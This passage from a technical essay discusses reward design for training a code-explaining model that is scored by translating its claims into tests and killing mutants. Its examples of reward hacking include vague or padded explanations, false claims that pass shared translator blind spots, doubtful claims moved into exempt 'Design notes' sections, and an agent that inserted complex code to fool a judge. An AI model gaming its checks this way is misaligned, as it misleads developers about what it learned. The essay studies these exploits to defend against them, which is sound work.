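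A developer could easily lose the copy mutant when removing mutants that don't change behavior. Benchmarks filter out such mutants because no explanation can kill them. Endres and colleagues kept only mutants that return a different value from the original on at least one test input. The copy mutant returns the same values as top_k, so this rule would discard it. Zhang and Zhai discarded mutants that pass all of a project's existing tests, so they would keep the copy mutant only if one of those tests checked the caller's list. They chose methods whose tests run at least 90% of the lines, but they acknowledge that such tests can still check too little. A translator and a set of mutants can therefore both miss side effects without anyone intending it.

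For a reward, it seems safer to keep mutants that might behave like the original function. A mutant that does behave like the original multiplies the kill rate of every explanation of that function by the same factor, and GRPO cancels nearly all of this effect when it divides by the standard deviation. But a missing mutant changes which explanation scores highest. A graded kill rate also seems better than requiring every kill. Even the strongest models usually failed to kill all the mutants in Zhang and Zhai's benchmark, so an all-or-nothing rule would often give every explanation in a group a score of zero.

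The main drawback of mutants is the time it takes to run them. Garg and colleagues report that filtering conditions with all available mutants took 91 minutes for one small method. Using a single well-chosen mutant took 30 seconds and kept 21 of the 27 useful conditions. An explanation makes far fewer claims than the thousands of candidate conditions their tool screens, but eight explanations with 20 claims each, tested on 25 mutants, would still need 4,000 extra test runs every time the function came up in training. A smaller set of mutants would need fewer runs but would be easier for the explainer to learn.

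### Which blind spots to fix first

When developers don't have time to fix every translation error, a toy experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) suggests starting with errors that recur across many functions. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted some wrong answers, and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. That share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, but ended at 16% when the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64.

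This happens because the problems share the model's parameters. Training on a problem that rejects a wrong answer makes the model less likely to give that answer on other problems, and training on one that accepts it makes the model more likely to. When the researchers gave every problem its own copy of the model, the pattern disappeared.

They then compared two repairs that each removed the same number of accepted errors. Removing the error common to all problems left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate. The wrong answers in this experiment were identical two-digit strings, while false claims about side effects come in many wordings. The result still supports fixing a translator that mishandles side effects everywhere before fixing a larger number of unrelated bad tests.

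### A second translator

A developer could also have two translators write separate tests for each claim and pass the claim only if both tests pass. Suppose each translator accepts 20% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent, the pair accepts only 4% of false claims but rejects 19% of true ones. The gap between the pass rates of true and false claims grows from 70 to 77 percentage points, a modest gain for twice as much translation. If the translators always make the same errors, nothing improves. Even if their errors overlap only partly, training would tend to favor the false claims that both translators miss.

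The best available evidence suggests that language models share many of these errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared a weak and a strong grading model with a panel of three other models. The weak grader wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. A translator could do the same with a claim such as "returns the k largest scores and leaves the input unchanged" if the decomposer failed to split it. However, these models were grading medical and scientific answers, not translating claims, so translators could share fewer errors.

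We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trains a model against several translators. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites a 2024 paper on reward models in general by Eisenstein and colleagues, whose title gives the result that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

The second translator may be more useful if it never affects the reward. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of robotics research, recommends scoring outputs once with the checker used in training and once with a panel that the model has never trained against. A model that has really improved should do well on both. Every 25 training steps, the rubric experiment measured how many of the criteria newly credited by the training grader since the previous check were rejected by the whole panel. That share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with the weak grader, but stayed between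 15% and 21% with the strong one.

A held-out translator can only detect errors that it doesn't share with the training translator. It also loses some independence if developers repeatedly choose models or adjust rewards based on its results.

Developers can also repair the checker when they find an exploit. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that when its verifier was used as a reward, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on output style stopped the exploit in follow-up experiments. This repair was made by hand between experiments, and there seems to be no published case of a translator being retrained as the explainer changed. The style check worked because the bad outputs looked strange, so it would not catch D, which is short and clear.

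### Having people check passed claims

Moya and colleagues prove a limit on what any monitor can learn from one checker. If the checker accepts both correct and wrong answers, its training record looks the same whichever accepted answers are the wrong ones. More logging helps only if it includes other information about correctness. Warning signs such as a rising number of claims can still be useful, but interpreting them requires an assumption about what exploitation looks like.

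One remedy is to check whether some of the accepted answers are correct. In one experiment, researchers trained a small Qwen model to replace digits according to rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After ordinary training with GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the training also used true correctness labels for a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct.

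The correction uses the labeled errors to find a change in the model's parameters that makes such errors less likely. It then removes the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, so the model replaces accepted errors with correct answers instead of producing fewer accepted answers. The labels in this experiment were perfect and required no human work. With 4,000 functions, eight explanations per function and five passed claims per explanation, people labeling a quarter of the passed claims would have to check 40,000 in a single pass through the data.

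Finding a blind spot takes much less work than correcting for it. If 1% of passed claims are false in a particular way, reviewers who can recognize the error have a 95% chance of finding at least one example in a random sample of 300 passed claims.

### The remedies compared

The table combines these results with the remedies from earlier sections. Its entries for code explanations are inferences.

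| Remedy | Vagueness | Padding | Blind spots | Main cost | Likely next exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score for untranslatable claims | Reduces it if the score is low enough | No effect | No effect | Measuring pass rates for each kind of claim | Leaving out difficult cases |
| Claim filter such as Core | Little effect | Removes obvious and repeated claims | No effect | Comparing every pair of claims | Many different worked examples |
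| Relevance judge | Some effect | Some effect | No effect, and may prefer D | One or more model calls per explanation | Writing that appeals to the judge |
| Mutant kills | Gives vague text no credit | Stops it if credit goes to mutants instead of claims | Helps where a mutant changes the behavior | Running each test on every mutant | Paraphrasing the code |
| Second translator in the reward | No effect | No effect | Catches errors the two don't share | Twice the translation, and more true claims rejected | False claims that both mistranslate |
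| Held-out translator | No effect | No effect | Reveals unshared errors but doesn't penalize them | Translating a sample again | None, unless developers tune against it |
| Human audit of passed claims | No effect, since vague text never passes a test | Detects it if reviewers also judge relevance | Detects common ones | Reviewers' time | Errors that are rare or hard to notice |

Rewarding mutant kills is the only remedy in the table that works against all three exploits, though it works only partly against blind spots. A reasonable combination would be to reward kills, use a held-out translator, and have people audit a small set of claims, made up of those on which the two translators disagree and a random sample of the rest. The random sample can catch errors caused by a blind spot the translators share, because they will agree on those claims.

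### Valuable text that no test can check

Some of the most useful sentences in an explanation can't become tests. An explanation of top_k might say that the function sorts in place to save memory, that it exists to fill a leaderboard, or that a heap would be faster when k is small and the list is long. The code doesn't record the design reason in the first claim or the developer's intent in the second. A benchmark could check the third, but the result would depend on the machine and the data. *CASCADE* first asks a language model to list only the testable behavior in the documentation, so it would normally drop claims like these before writing any tests.

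The main objection to penalizing text that can't be translated into tests is that it would teach the explainer to omit useful reasons along with vague statements. The translator can't produce a test for either "sorts in place to save memory" or "makes an appropriate selection", so the penalty applies to both.

A reward based on kills partly avoids this problem. It doesn't need to penalize untranslatable text, because B kills no mutants and scores zero anyway. But such text earns nothing, so training doesn't encourage the explainer to keep it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, conciseness and relevance declined under a reward that put about 90% of its weight on including particular content. This is the closest evidence that unrewarded qualities can get worse. Nobody has measured whether design reasons disappear from code explanations in the same way.

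One countermeasure is to score untestable text separately, with a judge that reads the code and, where possible, the project's history. Without that history, the judge can only assess whether a stated reason for the code sounds plausible, so the explainer could earn credit for inventing one.

A consistency check might catch some invented reasons. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's reasons for a bug fix by changing the faulty program. Some changes preserve the bug and others alter it. The model explains how to fix each version, then judges whether that explanation also applies to the original. If its answers contradict each other, the method flags the original explanation as incorrect. On 1,756 human-labeled explanations, on average, 92% of those flagged were incorrect, and the method caught 64% of the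 incorrect ones. These averages imply that most explanations in the dataset were incorrect, which makes high precision easier to reach. The method also misses incorrect explanations when the model's answers are consistent, and using it as a training reward could make such errors more common.

The other reply is to exempt a labeled passage, such as a section headed "Design notes", from testing. A model can then move doubtful claims there. If A puts its false claim about the ValueError under that heading, S/T rises to 5/5. Models already exploit rules about labeled sections. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes models trained on medical multiple-choice questions that put their reasoning outside the required section or revealed the answer early. It proposes penalties for breaking the required structure.

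A structural penalty wouldn't catch a false claim under a permitted heading. The checker would also have to run the decomposer and translator on the exempt passage and score any claim they can test, so that only untestable text stays exempt. A model could still put vague sentences there, but they wouldn't raise its reward, and a length limit would keep them from obscuring the rest of the explanation. This seems better than penalizing all untranslatable text, though people would still need to read some of the exempt passages, because the checker wouldn't detect an invented design reason.

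### What to log during training

The average reward can't show which of these things is happening. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* makes this point about its own training curve, where a rising reward could mean better programs, valid syntax or successful cheating. Four other numbers would distinguish the explanations of top_k. The table assumes that a second translator writes a faithful test for D's false claim.

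| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, S/T | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Claims checked | 6 | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| Untranslatable share of statements | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Mutants killed per checked claim | 0.67 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Claims on which the translators agree | 6 of 6 | 1 of 1 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 4 |

B stands out for its share of untranslatable claims, C for making many claims but killing few mutants per claim, and D for the disagreement between translators. The number of mutants killed per claim would also reveal padding with worked examples, because 14 more examples kill no additional mutants.

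The trend in the number of claims matters more than any single value, since a complicated function needs more claims than a simple one. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, the number of cited features in the sufficiency runs rose above that of nearly every other run within the first third of training, while word counts looked normal. A combined score can hide this padding. On real authorization policies, the padding model had the highest combined score of any model because citing nearly everything gave it a recall of 0.965, but its precision of 0.702 was tied for the lowest.

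Developers should also record these numbers separately for claims about return values, errors, side effects and performance. If 5% of claims concern side effects and the translators disagree on half of them, overall agreement can still be above 97%. If the training translator passes more and more claims about side effects while the held-out translator doesn't, someone should read a sample of those claims before the run continues.
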